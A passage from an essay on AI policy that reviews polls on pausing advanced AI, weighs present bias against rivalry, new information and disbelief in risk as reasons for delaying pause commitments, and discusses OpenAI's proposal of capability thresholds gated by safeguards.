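| Future of Life Institute | 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers proved it safe |
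| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 67% favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations existed, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly |

The first two figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute asked about an immediate pause, while Verasight gave no start date. The questions also differed in which systems they covered and what would end the pause, so the similar results don't necessarily mean that the start date matters little to people. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which is a reason to check its wording carefully.

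The third figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People who worry about AI's speed do not always support a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safeguards to either a ban or no regulation.

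In a better poll, the pollster would ask a random half of the sample about a one-year pause starting next month, and the rest about the same pause starting in two years. Greater support for the later pause would be consistent with present bias, but also with a belief that AI will be more dangerous by then. The pollster could distinguish between these explanations by asking the second group again two years later. If nothing important had changed and many people now wanted to wait another two years, present bias would be a likely reason. Even then, the answers might not predict votes, since people give up nothing by supporting a pause in a survey.

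### What would count as evidence of present bias?

Rivalry, new information and disbelief in the risk would produce much the same record as present bias. Fear of rivals will lead a developer to keep working today and support a joint pause later. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A developer that learns something alarming will ask for a slowdown it used to reject, which is how Amodei explains his own change of mind. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will refuse to slow down at all. Condon reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown and has said the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes", because it is ahead of China. As with late bills and parking fines, the dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations from present bias.

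The strongest evidence of procrastination would be a decision-maker who breaks a pause commitment after its conditions have been met, sets a new date, and then does the same again. Suppose a government promises to pause when AI passes a particular test, and records in advance what it expects the pause to cost and how it expects its rivals to behave. AI passes the test, and both predictions prove correct. If the government still postpones the pause until next year, sincerely expecting to act then, and next year postpones it again for the same reason, the other explanations become much less likely. The case would be stronger still if the government had turned down a binding commitment because it thought it would not need one.

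None of the pledges so far allows such a clear test, but a recent proposal might. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and plans to publish its own progress on that measure. If it also committed to a specific threshold, outsiders could see when a halt was due and whether OpenAI kept to it.
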